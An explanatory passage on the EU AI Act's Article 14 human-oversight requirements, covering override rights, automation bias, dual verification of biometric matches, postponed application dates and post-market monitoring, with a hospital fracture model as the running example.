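According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows that article of the EU's AI Act as it stood in July 2026, a provider must supply a high-risk AI system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, watch for unexpected performance and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any situation and stop the system safely. These duties apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

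Article 14 requires that overseers can "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which it calls automation bias. It doesn't prescribe a confidence score or a measure of distance from the training data, or require evidence that overrides improve decisions. A hospital could therefore comply with the text of the article even if its doctors used a working override button mostly to replace right answers with wrong ones.

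Awareness of automation bias may also not be enough to prevent it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the experiment with hidden predictions, clinicians missed more of the needed treatments even though they had confirmed beforehand that a missing score didn't mean the patient was healthy.

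The law goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. The second check adds less if both people have seen the AI's match first, because they may then make the same mistake.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Medical devices are in the second category, so the later date would probably apply to the hospital's fracture model. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one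 reason for the delay. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

Providers will also have to monitor their systems after sale. The law firm Steptoe notes that this duty survived the 2026 amendments, and that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by September 2027. A provider can track how its model performs across many hospitals, but it can't easily learn how accurate each hospital's doctors are, so each hospital will still have to make the comparison between model and doctors that an override depends on.

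The rules apply to systems in use before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.
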